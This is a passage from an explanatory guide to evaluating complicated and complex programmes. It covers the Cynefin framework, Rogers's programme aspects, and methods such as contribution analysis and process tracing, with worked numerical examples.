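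2. They give each corner of an empty wall a meaning. In one corner everyone knows the right answer, in another an expert could know it, in the third it becomes clear only afterwards, and in the last there is none. If they can, they choose an item to represent each extreme.
3. They place the remaining items as if elastic bands from the four corners were pulling on each one. They compare neighbouring items and keep moving them until the pattern makes sense.
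4. They draw lines around the items that clearly belong to one domain. This usually leaves a large area of disorder in the middle.
5. They pull the lines inwards, discussing each item they meet. If an item lies across a line, they split it and put the pieces on different sides.

A health service might begin with a note that reads "vaccination clinics". If half the group pulls it towards clear and half towards complex, they may find that some are thinking of the injections and others of families who distrust the nurses. They can then write a separate note for each.

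Kurtz and Snowden encourage people to talk while they place the items. In their experience, silence does not make a group more equal, because people watch where the boss puts things. They prefer to separate senior and junior staff and compare the results. They report that nearly every exercise ends in surprise. One group had to include accidents in its imagined histories. When the accidents turned out to be the only items in its chaotic domain, a participant said, "We are being complacent, aren't we?"

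The wiki article *3-points* describes the version the company now recommends. This version starts with three examples (ordered, complex and chaotic) and usually has 15 to 25 items. At least three groups, ideally of five to seven people, work separately on copies of the same items. The organisers put like-minded people together so that the groups differ as much as possible. Everyone then discusses what is the same, what is different and what is surprising. To settle disagreements, they can form mixed groups and repeat the exercise with only the disputed items.

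Even trained groups find it hard to leave drawing the framework's domains until last. Snowden tells trainees that the data comes before the framework, then gives them a pile of hexagons and a blank sheet. In the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David's Day 2021 (2 of 3)* (2021), he reports that some groups start by drawing a two-by-two grid and others all five domains. Only a few arrange the hexagons first and draw the lines afterwards, which he considers correct.

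### Who decides the category

Kurtz and Snowden call Cynefin a sense-making framework because of the order in which groups do the work. In a categorisation framework, the boxes exist before the work starts, and everybody wants to be in one of them, often the one at the top right. Kurtz and Snowden say that no Cynefin domain is better than another, and that the framework concerns how people perceive a situation rather than "objective" reality.

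This leaves room for self-interest. Kurtz and Snowden observed that people pull a disputed issue towards the domain where they feel most powerful, and pull harder the more important the issue is. Those who like stability want rules, experts want research, politicians want more contacts, and would-be dictators want a crisis. Evaluators face the same temptation. A specialist in trials may classify a programme as complicated when a consultant who sells workshops would classify it as complex. The Cynefin Company similarly says that people who can choose any position on a spectrum from chaotic to stable settle where they are most comfortable, while a boundary forces them to pick a side.

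The Cynefin Company's *More ways of using Cynefin in evaluation* (2011), written by an evaluator, describes a workshop in Scotland on health care for isolated old people in rural areas. Two senior medics there put the same issue in different domains, one in complex and the other in complicated. They had understood the issue differently and were managing it in conflicting ways. They talked it over and agreed within ten minutes. The evaluator concludes that neither had been right or wrong, and that the exercise was valuable for what they learned.

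That conclusion holds if the medics had different parts of the problem in mind. But if both meant the same service and only one expected last year's solution to work again, at least one of them was mistaken, and next year's results could show which. They might also have discovered their disagreement in ordinary conversation, without the framework. The post doesn't report how they settled it or whether patients benefited.

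The same evaluator doubts that baking a cake, the standard example of a simple task, is really simple, because its physics and chemistry are complicated, perhaps even complex. But a cook with a recipe can ignore them and usually gets a cake, so baking is still a simple problem under the repeatability test. Two people who disagree about how to classify a programme may only be answering different questions, one about how it works inside and the other about how reliably it succeeds.

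Snowden and Boone's own examples show how easily people confuse these questions. They call the engineers' work in the film *Apollo 13* complex, because nobody knew beforehand which of the spare materials on board would save the astronauts. But the engineers' solution would have worked again on an identical spacecraft with the same fault, so by the repeatability test the problem was complicated, even though they had to solve it under severe time pressure.

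Critics have called the framework confusing, its terms ambiguous and its foundations weak. Snowden uses "chaos" in several senses, which supports the complaint about terms. Emiliani, in *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework*, argues that it overlooks institutional power and adds a "Closed" domain to represent it. Browning and Boudès, in *The use of narrative to understand and respond to complexity*, compare Snowden's evidence with that of Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist. Weick did field studies of firefighters, jazz orchestras and aircraft carriers, whereas Snowden presents his ideas to workshop participants and uses his interpretation of their responses as evidence.

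Kurtz and Snowden answer the charge of weak foundations by saying that the framework's value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on how people make sense of things and decide. That is a reasonable standard for a tool, but whether a tool improves decisions is itself an empirical question. Answering it would require comparing groups that used Cynefin with similar groups that spent the same time in ordinary discussion, not just observing surprise at the end of a workshop. Snowden and Boone also discuss what would have happened if Gasior had "misread" his situation, and leaders can misread a situation only if some of its features don't depend on their perception.

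Neither Kurtz and Snowden nor Snowden and Boone report how often independent judges choose the same domain. *3-points* compares groups but treats their differences as material for discussion and gives no rate of agreement. The final pattern on the wall can't be used to calculate one because the participants have been persuading each other during the session, a problem Snowden raises in his warning about jelly beans.

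A test of whether evaluators agree on the categories would be easy to run. Suppose two evaluators independently classify 100 descriptions of programme activities. Each calls 60 of them complicated, 30 complex and 10 clear, and they agree on 70. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 46, since 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, which here is (0.70 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.44. With agreement this low, it would be risky to let one person choose an evaluation method based on the category.

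The Cynefin Company's 2021 training update describes sets of practice examples, such as film scenes, that represent particular domains, along with planned handouts showing the intended positions. Trainers could use these examples to count how often people working alone choose the intended domain. Until someone publishes such figures, it is sensible for several people to classify a programme separately and write down their reasons before they discuss it.

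### Cynefin and the three kinds of problem

Simon Fraser University's *Cynefin* places Glouberman and Zimmerman's three examples in the corresponding Cynefin domains. The match is close but not exact, because Cynefin's ordered domains depend on who can see the answer. Cynefin also has two domains that the older scheme lacks, chaotic and confused. Evaluators will seldom need the chaotic domain, because people rarely commission impact evaluations during an emergency. The confused domain is more useful, because it lets evaluators record that they don't yet agree which domain a problem belongs to.

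| Glouberman and Zimmerman | Cynefin | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clear | A simple problem has a tested procedure; in a clear situation everyone can also see that it is the right one |
| Complicated | Complicated | Research can turn a complicated situation into a clear one, but a moon rocket needs several kinds of specialist even after many launches |
| Complex | Complex | Both schemes expect success not to carry over reliably; Cynefin adds parallel probes |
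| No counterpart | Chaotic | People act first, to restore some stability |
| No counterpart | Confused | People split the situation into parts and sort each one |

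## Classifying the parts of a programme instead of the whole

Groups that use Cynefin split a situation into parts when they can't agree on where it belongs. Rogers (2008) recommends doing something similar with every programme, classifying its parts rather than the whole, because a complex programme may contain simple parts whose causes are well known. She notes that Glouberman and Zimmerman classified problems, and that other writers later applied the three categories to whole programmes and even to general medical practice.

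Evaluators who call a whole vaccination campaign complex may neglect the doses and injections, which a results chain handles well. If they call it simple, they may never ask why one district refuses the vaccine. Classifying each part separately lets them use a results chain for the doses and injections and study the refusals another way.

An evaluator who looks only at a programme's separate tasks may miss what matters most, as can happen with raising a child. Rogers's list reduces that risk because its five aspects describe how people run a programme and how it produces its results, rather than individual pieces of work such as a clinic or a training course. This includes how those pieces affect one another.

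| Aspect | Simple version | Harder version | Rogers's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | One organisation | Many agencies, often in different places and professions | Complicated |
| Simultaneous paths | One causal path | Several paths that must all succeed | Complicated |
| Alternative paths | The same mechanism everywhere | Different mechanisms in different contexts | Complicated |
| Feedback and disproportionate effects | Results in proportion to effort | Loops and tipping points | Complex |
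| Emergent outcomes | Outcomes named in advance | Outcomes that arise during the work | Complex |

Rogers found her examples by searching published evaluations, looking for images of logic models online and going through her own projects. She offers them as illustrations rather than best practice. They show that evaluators can draw all five aspects, but not that doing so leads to better conclusions. She quotes Stufflebeam, who argued in 2004 that programme theory makes little sense as a basis for evaluation because nobody can work out all the relevant variables of a real project beforehand. Rogers does not want diagrams in which everything connects to everything, and says the skill lies in knowing when to simplify.

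### Many agencies, one plan

A parasitic worm causes river blindness, and blackflies that breed in fast-flowing rivers spread it. In 1974 a partnership began working to control the disease in West Africa. According to the World Bank's *The Fight against Riverblindness* (2014), the partnership included eleven countries, four international sponsors and many companies and charities. Robert McNamara, the Bank's president at the time, recalled that some of the countries were "hardly on speaking terms".

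Rogers still calls this aspect complicated rather than complex, because the partners understood the cause and agreed on a plan. Helicopters sprayed insecticide on the rivers to kill the larvae. If the spraying lasted about 20 years, the worms already living in people would die out and no flies would pass on new ones. Evaluators mainly faced logistical problems, such as getting eleven governments to collect comparable data.

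One logic model can serve a programme like this, as long as evaluators report each jurisdiction separately before they combine the figures. Otherwise the total can hide a local failure. If ten equally affected countries cut infections by 95% and the eleventh achieves nothing, the combined reduction is still 86%. The World Bank reports that the real programme halted transmission and virtually eliminated the disease throughout the eleven countries, but *Reaching the last mile* makes an exception for Sierra Leone, where a ten-year civil war interrupted the work. A single country's total can also hide a local problem. *Entomological assessment of the transmission following recrudescence of onchocerciasis* concerns the Comoé Valley in Burkina Faso, where transmission came back after the spraying stopped.

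### Paths that must all succeed

The eleven countries also depended on one another, because the flies crossed borders. Cheke, Hawkes and Carnaghi (2024) review the evidence in *Short- and Long-Range Dispersal by Members of the Simulium damnosum Complex*. In 1975, the first season of spraying, workers caught unexpectedly many flies along two rivers in Côte d'Ivoire, although the treated stretches contained few larvae or none. Researchers found that flies were regularly travelling as far as 300 km, and occasionally 500 km, from untreated rivers. On one of the two rivers, 5 to 15% of the flies caught in 1976 carried the parasite. When the programme later expanded west, flies invaded parts of Guinea and Mali until workers treated rivers in Sierra Leone, some more than 500 km away.

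A national team could therefore do its own work perfectly and still find infected flies on its rivers. An evaluator who judged each team by its local fly count would blame the wrong people. Rogers suggests the logic model might have shown each site as a separate path, all necessary for the final outcome.

Her main example of simultaneous paths is a maternal and child health service. Its staff gave parents expert advice on nutrition, such as waiting until a baby was at least four months old before introducing solid food. They also tried to build parents' confidence. The two aims sometimes conflicted, because a mother who hears repeatedly that she is feeding her baby wrongly may start to doubt herself. The staff wanted both paths in the diagram so that new colleagues and other agencies could see why the service did not simply deliver stronger messages about food.

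Suppose that 60% of the mothers follow the feeding advice, 80% feel confident, and the two are unrelated. If a family benefits only when the mother both follows the advice and feels confident, 48% of families benefit. The service then adopts a sterner tone, which raises the share who follow the advice to 80% but lowers the share who feel confident to 50%. Now only 40% of families benefit, but an evaluator who measures feeding alone reports an improvement of a third. To prevent this mistake, the diagram needs two arrows that meet at the outcome, marked as jointly required, and the evaluator needs data on both feeding and confidence.

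### Different paths in different places

Alternative paths are drawn almost the same way, as parallel rows of boxes and arrows, but any one of them can be enough. In Rogers's example, security cameras in car parks might reduce theft by attracting more drivers, who then watch one another's cars, or by helping the police catch thieves. The first path works only if the car park has empty spaces, and the second only in areas where new thieves will not soon replace those arrested.

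The idea comes from research for the British Home Office. Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, listed nine ways in which cameras might reduce car crime and looked for signs of them in six English schemes. Four of the nine show how much depends on the setting:

| How cameras might reduce theft | What it requires | Evidence from the six schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Police catch the thieves | A few thieves who commit most of the crimes | Almost no arrests resulted from the cameras |
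| More drivers use the car park and watch over it | Spare spaces during the day | In Hull, daytime use rose by only about 9% |
| Guards go quickly to wherever there is trouble | Guards or police close by | Likely only in Hartlepool |
| Thieves think they are more likely to be caught | Cameras that thieves notice and believe in | Fits most of the schemes, but nobody asked the thieves |

The results give little support to either path that Rogers mentions. In Hull, car thefts fell from 27 to 3 between comparable periods before and after the cameras were installed, but by only 6% in the city centre as a whole. Tilley judged the rise in use too small to explain the change. In Lewisham, recorded car crimes fell from 24 to 6, although one of the four cameras was a dummy and the pictures were too poor to identify anyone. After eighteen months, the cameras had led to no arrests. Thieves' fear of being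 caught is the most plausible explanation, but drivers may also have locked their cars more carefully once they saw the warning signs.

A council that copied one of these schemes without knowing how it worked could easily waste its money. If cameras work by attracting drivers, they won't help a car park that commuters already fill by half past eight. A cheap system with prominent signs may be enough if cameras work by frightening thieves. Evaluators usually present alternative paths in a table like the one above because it has room for the conditions each path needs.

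Rogers adds that the counterfactual can mislead when there are several ways to reach the same outcome. Suppose the cameras scare away the only car thief in town a day before the police would have arrested him. A comparison with what would have happened otherwise shows almost no effect. That is the right answer for a council that wants to know what difference its cameras made, but it would mislead another town that wants to know whether cameras can deter thieves.

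### Loops and thresholds

Most logic models show one pass from activities to impact, but many programmes depend on a virtuous circle, in which an early success creates the conditions for the next. Rogers says that evaluators of such programmes need early evidence of small changes and must keep tracking them. The diagram needs an arrow that runs backwards, and the evaluator needs to quantify the loop's strength.

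Suppose a programme brings 10 people into a group whose members recruit others. The newcomers recruit at the same rate as everyone else, and nobody leaves. If the group grows by a share *g* each year, the programme's contribution after five years is 10(1 + *g*)⁵ people. That is about 25 people at 20% growth, 37 at 30% and 54 at 40%. If growth is really 30%, miscounting the original recruits as 12 raises the estimate from 37 to 45, while putting growth at 40% raises it to 54. The estimate therefore depends more on the recruitment loop than on anything the programme's staff did. Yet the staff can count their recruits exactly but can only guess at the growth rate.

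Watching the group for a year does not help much. If it has 100 members and grows by 30% a year on average, chance alone will make the number of newcomers vary between about 19 and 41 in most years, so an evaluator can't use a single count to tell 20% growth from 40%. The group's overall growth rate also wouldn't show whether newcomers recruit more or fewer people than older members do.

Growth from a loop also stops at some limit. Suppose the same group can support only 300 members because there are 300 paid positions. Without the programme, its 100 members become 286 after four years and reach 300 in the fifth. With the 10 extra people, it reaches 300 by the fourth year. The programme has then added 14 people, but a year later it has added none, because it only filled the positions sooner. An evaluator who used the formula for year five would have reported 37 extra people.

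Thresholds produce a different kind of error. Rogers cites a 1996 review by Batterham and colleagues, which found that patients recovering from disabling conditions often had to reach a certain level before their gains were useful enough to last. For example, a patient who can just manage the stairs will practise on them every day, while one who falls slightly short may lose their progress.

Now suppose that a group survives only if it has more than 100 members, and that a programme adds 4. A group of 95 grows to 99 and collapses anyway. A group of 97 grows to 101 and survives. A group of 101 would have survived without help. The programme therefore changes whether a group survives only if the group starts with 97 to 100 members.

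An average would not describe any of these groups. If starting sizes from 81 to 120 are equally common, the programme saves one group in ten, and an evaluator who studies ten groups has about a 35% chance of seeing no effect. The logic model should therefore state the threshold next to the arrow, and the evaluator should record how far each group started from that threshold.

Credit also becomes hard to divide. If three programmes each supplied 4 of the 101 members, each can truthfully report that the group would have collapsed without its help. A funder who adds up the three reports will count 303 members, although the group has only 101.

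Rogers labels this whole aspect complex, but if the growth rate or the threshold stays the same for the next group, the repeatability test would classify it as complicated rather than complex.

### Outcomes that appear along the way

Rogers distinguishes emergent outcomes, which take shape during the work along with the means of reaching them, from outcomes that evaluators do not yet understand. In the second case, evaluators may come to understand the programme better as they watch it, and can then predict how the next one will turn out. She considers emergent outcomes appropriate for problems that nobody knows how to solve, for partnerships that have to negotiate their aims, and for programmes that build a community's general capacity to act.

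The Hartlepool cameras had a modest outcome of this kind. Staff began pointing them at nightclub exits around closing time and at football crowds. According to Tilley, nobody had planned these uses when the scheme began. An evaluator who counted only car thefts would have missed them and could not easily have measured their effect later, because nobody would have recorded how much trouble there was outside the nightclubs before the cameras arrived.

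Rogers recommends a series of logic models that the evaluator revises as the programme changes. However, this can let managers redefine success as whatever went well. If a programme could affect 20 outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look better even if the programme does nothing. Evaluators can limit this problem by dating each version of the model and noting whether each outcome was added before or after anyone saw the results.

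A programme to manage Striga in Africa shows how a changing model can work. Striga is a parasitic weed that Rogers describes as the most severe biological constraint on growing cereals south of the Sahara. The best combination of methods for controlling it varies from place to place, and researchers were still learning about the weed during the programme. The programme's logic model therefore showed repeated cycles in which villagers and researchers built up knowledge together, used it and revised it.

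*Impact pathway evaluation* (Douthwaite, Kuby and colleagues, 2003) sets out the method behind this model in two stages. First, the project maps how it expects to achieve impact, uses the map to manage its work, and revises it as people learn. Then, some time after the project has ended, an independent evaluator looks for plausible links between its outputs and wider benefits such as less poverty. This second stage partly guards against managers rewriting their goals to suit the results. *Impact pathway evaluation of an integrated Striga hermonthica control project* reports that monitoring in northern Nigeria identified changes farmers had made to the recommended methods, and that the project used those changes to improve its package. The paper left assessing long-term impact to a later study, so its clearest evidence is about learning.

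Not all agricultural funders followed this example. In *Towards a complexity-aware theory of change for participatory research programs*, Douthwaite and Hoffecker (2017) complained that leading research agencies and donors still assumed that research leads to adoption in a linear, predictable way, and so missed other important routes to impact.

### Health Action Zones

The hardest programmes to evaluate combine many sites with outcomes that emerge locally. Evaluators need a common framework to compare the sites, but each site needs the freedom to change its plans. In 1998 the British government created Health Action Zones in England, local partnerships to modernise health services and reduce health inequalities. They received extra money and flexibility, but had to show "early wins" as well as long-term change.

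Judge and Bauld (2001), in *Strong theory, flexible methods*, were optimistic that theories of change could help. They had found that the zones' first plans described problems and long-term goals well but contained little about what would connect them. Many plans included targets but no explanation of how to reach them. Judge and Bauld wanted the people involved to agree which measure should change at each step, for whom, by how much and by when. The more of these predictions came true, the more confidence everyone could have in the theory, though Judge and Bauld accepted that this could not rule out every other explanation for a result.

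Another team, which evaluated how the zones' partners worked together, became less hopeful. *Building Collaborative Capacity through 'Theories of Change'* (Sullivan, Barnes and Matka, 2002) noted that there was still little published evidence on how the approach worked in practice. *Evidence, Understanding and Complexity* (Barnes, Matka and Sullivan, 2003) discussed the approach's limits in capturing the many kinds of change the zones sought. Partners disagreed about goals, projects had different theories and sometimes several at once, and experts disputed the causes of health inequality. In a 2004 report that Rogers quotes, the team concluded that the zones had stretched the approach until it became "both methodologically and theoretically fragile".

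Judge and Bauld's reasoning helps explain why. A prediction that comes true supports a theory only if it could have failed. When dozens of projects each have their own theory and revise it as they go, some of the theories will almost certainly match events, so a match is weak evidence that the programme caused anything.

Complexity may be only part of the explanation. Judge and Bauld called the government's timetables "hopelessly unrealistic", and better plans might have made the approach more robust. But they did not think haste was the only cause, because community programmes in the United States had the same trouble linking their early activities to their long-term goals.

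Rogers reports that one solution is to draw a general model for the whole programme and let each site work out the details. Evaluators of an Australian scheme for strengthening communities did this with a diagram broad enough to cover leadership courses, volunteer training and local events. But a diagram that fits every project may be too vague for any result to contradict. Rogers also describes a case where the link to the final goal weakened. In Finland, evaluators of projects under the European Social Fund concentrated on outputs such as innovation and new networks, and neglected whether these had any connection to reducing unemployment.

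### Questions to ask about each part

Rogers's five aspects leave out adaptation, in which people or other living things change in response to the programme. The British government's guide *Handling complexity in policy evaluation* says that complexity has no single agreed definition, but lists adaptation or learning among the widely agreed features of complex adaptive systems.

Adaptation occurred even in the cases that Rogers uses to illustrate complicated aspects. Cheke and colleagues report that in 1980 blackflies became resistant to the river blindness programme's main insecticide, so a treatment that had worked on one river could fail on another. Car thieves seem to have adapted too. At a leisure centre near Wolverhampton, staff pointed the only camera at the car park during opening hours and at the roof after closing. Tilley reports that 17 of 22 car crimes took place before 8 pm in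 the months before the camera was installed, compared with 5 of 13 afterwards. In Hartlepool, the car parks with cameras did clearly better on thefts from cars for only nine months. These numbers are small, but they fit Tilley's view that cameras lose their effect once thieves realise how seldom anyone gets caught.

The repeatability test covers adaptation, so it belongs on the list with Rogers's five aspects. Evaluators should ask the following questions about each part of a programme. The first three identify complicated aspects. The fourth and fifth indicate that a part may be complex, and the last is the best single guide to whether it is.

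1. How many organisations have to cooperate, and can the evaluator see the results of each one?
2. Are there several paths that must all succeed, and does effort on one weaken another?
3. Might the programme work in different ways in different places, and what does each way require?
4. Do results feed back into their own causes or depend on a threshold, and how accurately does anyone know the strength of the loop or the position of the threshold?
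5. Could anyone have named the main outcomes before the work began?
6. If this part succeeds once, can a competent team expect it to succeed in the next case, even after people have had time to react to it?

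## Choosing evaluation methods for each part

The answers to these questions narrow the choice of method. Each aspect that makes a part complicated or complex breaks an assumption behind the results chain, so evaluators need a method that works without that assumption. The table below pairs these aspects with methods. Most methods in it appear in the UK government's *Magenta Book* or its supplement, *Handling complexity in policy evaluation*, although neither matches methods to aspects in quite this way.

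| What the evaluator finds | Assumption that fails | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| None of the aspects below (simple) | None | Indicator monitoring; before-and-after comparison |
| Many organisations (complicated) | One organisation controls the work | The same indicators for each organisation; contribution analysis |
| Several paths that must all succeed (complicated) | Results follow one causal path | A theory that shows every path, with data on each; comparison groups |
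| Different paths in different places (complicated) | The mechanism is the same everywhere | Comparison groups in each kind of setting; realist evaluation; qualitative comparative analysis |
| Loops or thresholds (complicated if they are stable, otherwise complex) | Results are proportional to effort | Repeated measurement; simulation modelling |
| Outcomes that emerge during the work (complex) | Somebody named the outcomes in advance | Repeated outcome collection; process tracing |
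| People who adapt to the programme (complex) | The setting stays stable | Evaluation embedded in the work; process tracing |

Contribution analysis and process tracing need more explanation than the other specialist methods. Outcome harvesting and most significant change are two ways to collect outcomes repeatedly, and developmental evaluation is the best-known form of evaluation embedded in the work being evaluated.

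| Method | What evaluators do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Realist evaluation | Test which mechanisms produce an outcome, for whom and in what circumstances | Takes a lot of time and knowledge of the subject |
| Qualitative comparative analysis | Compare cases to find combinations of conditions that go with success | Works best with 10 to 50 cases and consistent data |
| Outcome harvesting | Collect evidence of changes, then work back to what contributed to them | Takes a lot of staff time |
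| Most significant change | Collect stories of change and ask panels to pick the most important | Needs a skilled facilitator |
| Developmental evaluation | Work alongside the staff and give them rapid feedback | Evaluators may lose their independence |
| Participatory system mapping | Draw, with the people involved, how the factors influence one another | Misses factors that nobody in the room knows about |
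| Simulation modelling | Build a computer model and run it with and without the programme | Depends on the quality of the inputs and the logic |

For a simple part, staff can count what they deliver and measure the outcome before and after. The *Magenta Book* recommends this kind of study for a local programme with a single purpose and a stable setting, if results are expected within one to three years and little else could explain them. A project that brings water to a village is even easier to evaluate. If households then spend less time fetching water, the evaluator needs no comparison group, because nothing else is likely to have saved them that time.

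### Contribution analysis

Suppose cases of the disease fall from 1,000 to 500 in the year when the vaccination clinics open and the water board repairs the town's wells. In a similar town, the water board also repairs the wells but no clinics open, and cases fall from 1,000 to 700. The evaluator can then credit the clinics with about 200 of the 500 fewer cases, assuming the two towns would otherwise have changed in the same way.

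Often there is no second town. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is meant for that situation. It has six steps:

1. State the causal question. Did the clinics contribute to the fall in cases, given that the water board was repairing wells in the same year?
2. Write out the programme theory, the assumption behind each link and the main rival explanations. Here the theory assumes that the nurses kept the vaccine cold. The rivals are the wells and an unusually dry summer.
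3. Gather the evidence that already exists. The clinics have records of 9,000 injections, earlier trials show how well the vaccine protects people, and the water board knows when it repaired each well.
4. Write the contribution story and look for its weakest links. Nobody has checked the refrigerators, and the wells might explain the whole fall.
5. Collect new evidence on those links. The evaluator reads the refrigerators' temperature logs and counts cases in districts where the wells were still broken.
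6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if critics can still point to a serious gap.

If cases fell sharply even where the wells were broken, the wells can't be the whole explanation. The dry summer is still a possible explanation, and case counts from earlier dry summers would help the evaluator judge how likely it is.

Contribution analysis usually produces a reasoned argument rather than a number, which limits its use. The clinics contributed to the fall whether they prevented 10 of the 500 cases or 490, and a funder choosing between clinics and wells needs to know how many they prevented.

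Official advice differs on when to use the method. The UK government's *Magenta Book* advises against it when delivery or results vary widely, because it deals with average effects. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation* lists it as an approach for complex settings, but warns that methods of this kind can make evaluators think too linearly about those settings. The method is therefore safer for complicated parts, where the explanation for this year's results should also hold next year.

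### Process tracing

Now suppose one district refuses the vaccine for a year and then accepts it. The nurses have been meeting the district's elders and believe these meetings changed people's minds. But an outbreak in the next valley might have frightened families into accepting the vaccine. The evaluator has only one such district to study, and families elsewhere might react differently.

Process tracing tests explanations of a single case like this:

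1. The evaluator describes the supposed mechanism as a series of events and does the same for each rival.
2. Before looking at the evidence, the evaluator lists what each explanation should have left behind.
3. For each item, the evaluator estimates the chance of finding it if the explanation is true and if it is false.
4. The evaluator searches for the evidence and records what is missing as well as what turns up.
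5. The evaluator revises the confidence placed in each explanation.

Political scientists use the two chances in step 3 to distinguish four kinds of test. In the hypothetical figures below, the evaluator starts out 50% confident that the meetings changed people's minds.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the meetings worked | Chance if they did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
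|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Nurses say the meetings went well | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Hoop | Families came to the clinics only after the first meeting | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | Council minutes record that the nurses' answers persuaded the elders | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | Most families booked at a meeting, before news of the outbreak arrived | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

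In what evaluators call Bayesian updating, *p* is the chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, and *q* is the chance if it is false. Starting from 50%, confidence in the explanation rises to *p*/(*p* + *q*) if the evidence is found and falls to (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p* − *q*) if it is not. The council minutes would be strong support, but their absence would mean little, because many councils keep poor minutes. If families were already coming before the first meeting, the nurses' explanation is almost certainly wrong, but visits that began afterwards would only weakly support it.

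The percentages are judgements, and another evaluator might choose different ones. They also mislead if the evaluator counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten nurses say that the meetings went well, but all are repeating what their manager told them. An evaluator who treated their statements as independent would wrongly raise their confidence from 50% to 95%.

Both explanations may be true, since the outbreak could have brought families to the meetings. Even a convincing account of this district does not show that meetings will work in the next one. To learn whether they will, the evaluator has to trace several cases or watch what happens when the nurses try again.

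### Evaluators who work inside the programme

Process tracing needs an outcome to explain. When outcomes emerge during the work, evaluators have to keep asking what has changed, and they may have to continue after funding ends. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation* warns that an evaluation may end just before a tipping point, or before people return to their old habits.

In Michael Quinn Patton's developmental evaluation, the evaluator works inside the team. If the nurses find in March that families distrust the clinics, the evaluator can help them test home visits in April and report the results in May. An ordinary final report would come too late to help them. But an evaluator who has helped design the home visits is no longer a neutral judge of them. The supplement therefore considers such approaches less suitable when the findings must look rigorously objective. A funder who wants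 both quick feedback and an impartial verdict can pay an outsider for the verdict, as Douthwaite and colleagues proposed for agricultural projects.

### What complex methods cost

In the 2011 post for The Cynefin Company, an evaluator complains that colleagues tend to treat everything as complex, and calls this incorrect and wasteful. Simple parts need only cheap, reliable methods. Complicated parts cost more to evaluate because they may need several programme theories. Few methods exist for complex parts, and these often take a lot of time and money, so evaluators should use them only for the parts that need them.

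The post gives no figures, but matching the method to each part could save a lot of money. Suppose a programme has six simple parts, three complicated ones and one complex one, and that studying a part costs $2,000 with monitoring, $15,000 with contribution analysis and $60,000 with an embedded evaluator. Using monitoring for the simple parts, contribution analysis for the complicated ones and an embedded evaluator for the complex one would cost $117,000, compared with $600,000 for embedding an evaluator in all ten.

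The saving depends on classifying the parts correctly. Moving one part from monitoring to an embedded evaluator adds $58,000. If an embedded evaluator would prevent a $1 million failure that monitoring would miss, the extra cost is worthwhile when the chance of that failure exceeds about 6%. Evaluators should therefore spend more on a part that is probably simple if wrongly treating it as simple would be expensive.

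Methods for complex parts are not always the most expensive. A randomised trial with thousands of participants can easily cost more than tracing one case. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation* recommends system mapping as a quick way to bring together what people already know, even when money is short. A map can show which parts justify more expensive methods, although it doesn't measure impact.

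### Starting from the question

In the table of aspects, the nature of the part determines the method. Britain's aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), had found that experimental and statistical designs suited only a small proportion of its programmes. In *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations*, Stern, Stame and colleagues (2012) offered the ministry a different rule. As Aston and Apgar (2022) summarise it in *The Art and Craft of Bricolage in Evaluation*, the best method depends jointly on the evaluation's questions, the programme's attributes and the available designs. Evaluators call this the design triangle.

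The right method for evaluating the vaccination clinics depends on the question. A manager who asks how many people the nurses reached needs only a count. A health minister who asks how many cases the clinics prevented needs a comparison group or a model of infection, and a nurse who asks why families in one street stay away needs interviews. They could not all find the right method from a single label for the clinics, such as "simple" or "complex".

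The question can also rest on the mistaken assumption that a programme produces its effects alone. Stern and colleagues found that most development programmes work in combination with other factors, as part of a "causal package". If the clinics succeed only where the roads are good, measuring their separate effect doesn't help predict how they would do in a region without roads. Someone planning a programme there needs to know which conditions must be present together.

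The triangle has no rule for resolving conflicts between its corners. For example, a funder may want an exact number for a complex part where no comparison is possible. The evaluator then has to persuade the funder to ask a different question or to postpone the programme until someone has set up a comparison group. Otherwise, the funder will probably get a number that means very little.

Barbara Befani, a member of Stern's team, turned the rule into a spreadsheet with Michael O'Donnell of Bond, a British network of development charities. According to BetterEvaluation, their version divides the programme's attributes into what each method requires, such as enough cases or early data, and what it can do. The original tool covered 11 methods. Befani (2020) updated it in *Choosing Appropriate Evaluation Methods*, and it now scores each of 15 methods from 0 to 100. The user enters the questions,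 the practical conditions and any extra abilities that matter, such as detecting unintended outcomes.

The spreadsheet makes evaluators consider methods they might otherwise have ignored, and makes them state their reasons. But the scores come from expert judgements, so a high score shows only that experts expect a method to fit, not that evaluators who follow the tool reach better conclusions.

### Current official guidance

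The British government published a new edition of the *Magenta Book* in May 2026. *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (UK Government, 2026) lists six areas with substantial changes: value for money, "test and learn", benefits management, transparency, artificial intelligence and programmes for particular places. It does not list complexity, and the new edition still refers readers to the 2020 supplement for advice on it.

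The most relevant addition is the UK Government's annex *Test and Learn* (2026), which criticises the habit of designing a policy in detail and evaluating it only after spending most of the money. In the test-and-learn approach, teams start small, test the main elements in real conditions and change them in response to the findings. The approach resembles the probes Snowden recommends for complex situations, but officials can also use it for complicated ones.

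The new edition also encourages evaluators to publish their plans before they collect outcome data. Evaluators can do this for a complex part even when nobody can name its outcomes in advance. They can commit to a schedule for collecting outcomes and to rules for checking them, and leave the list of outcomes open. The UK government also allows evaluators to change their plans later, as long as they document and explain the changes.

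*The Complexity Evaluation Toolkit* (Bicket, Castellani and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the design triangle with purpose, system attributes and feasibility at its corners. It advises evaluators to deliver good-enough findings in time for a decision, and warns that managers may choose performance indicators before anyone understands the programme. Both the toolkit and the official supplement say there is no mechanical way to choose a design. Their agreement adds little evidence, because Bicket, Castellani and colleagues work with CECAN, the British research centre for evaluating complex policies that wrote the supplement.

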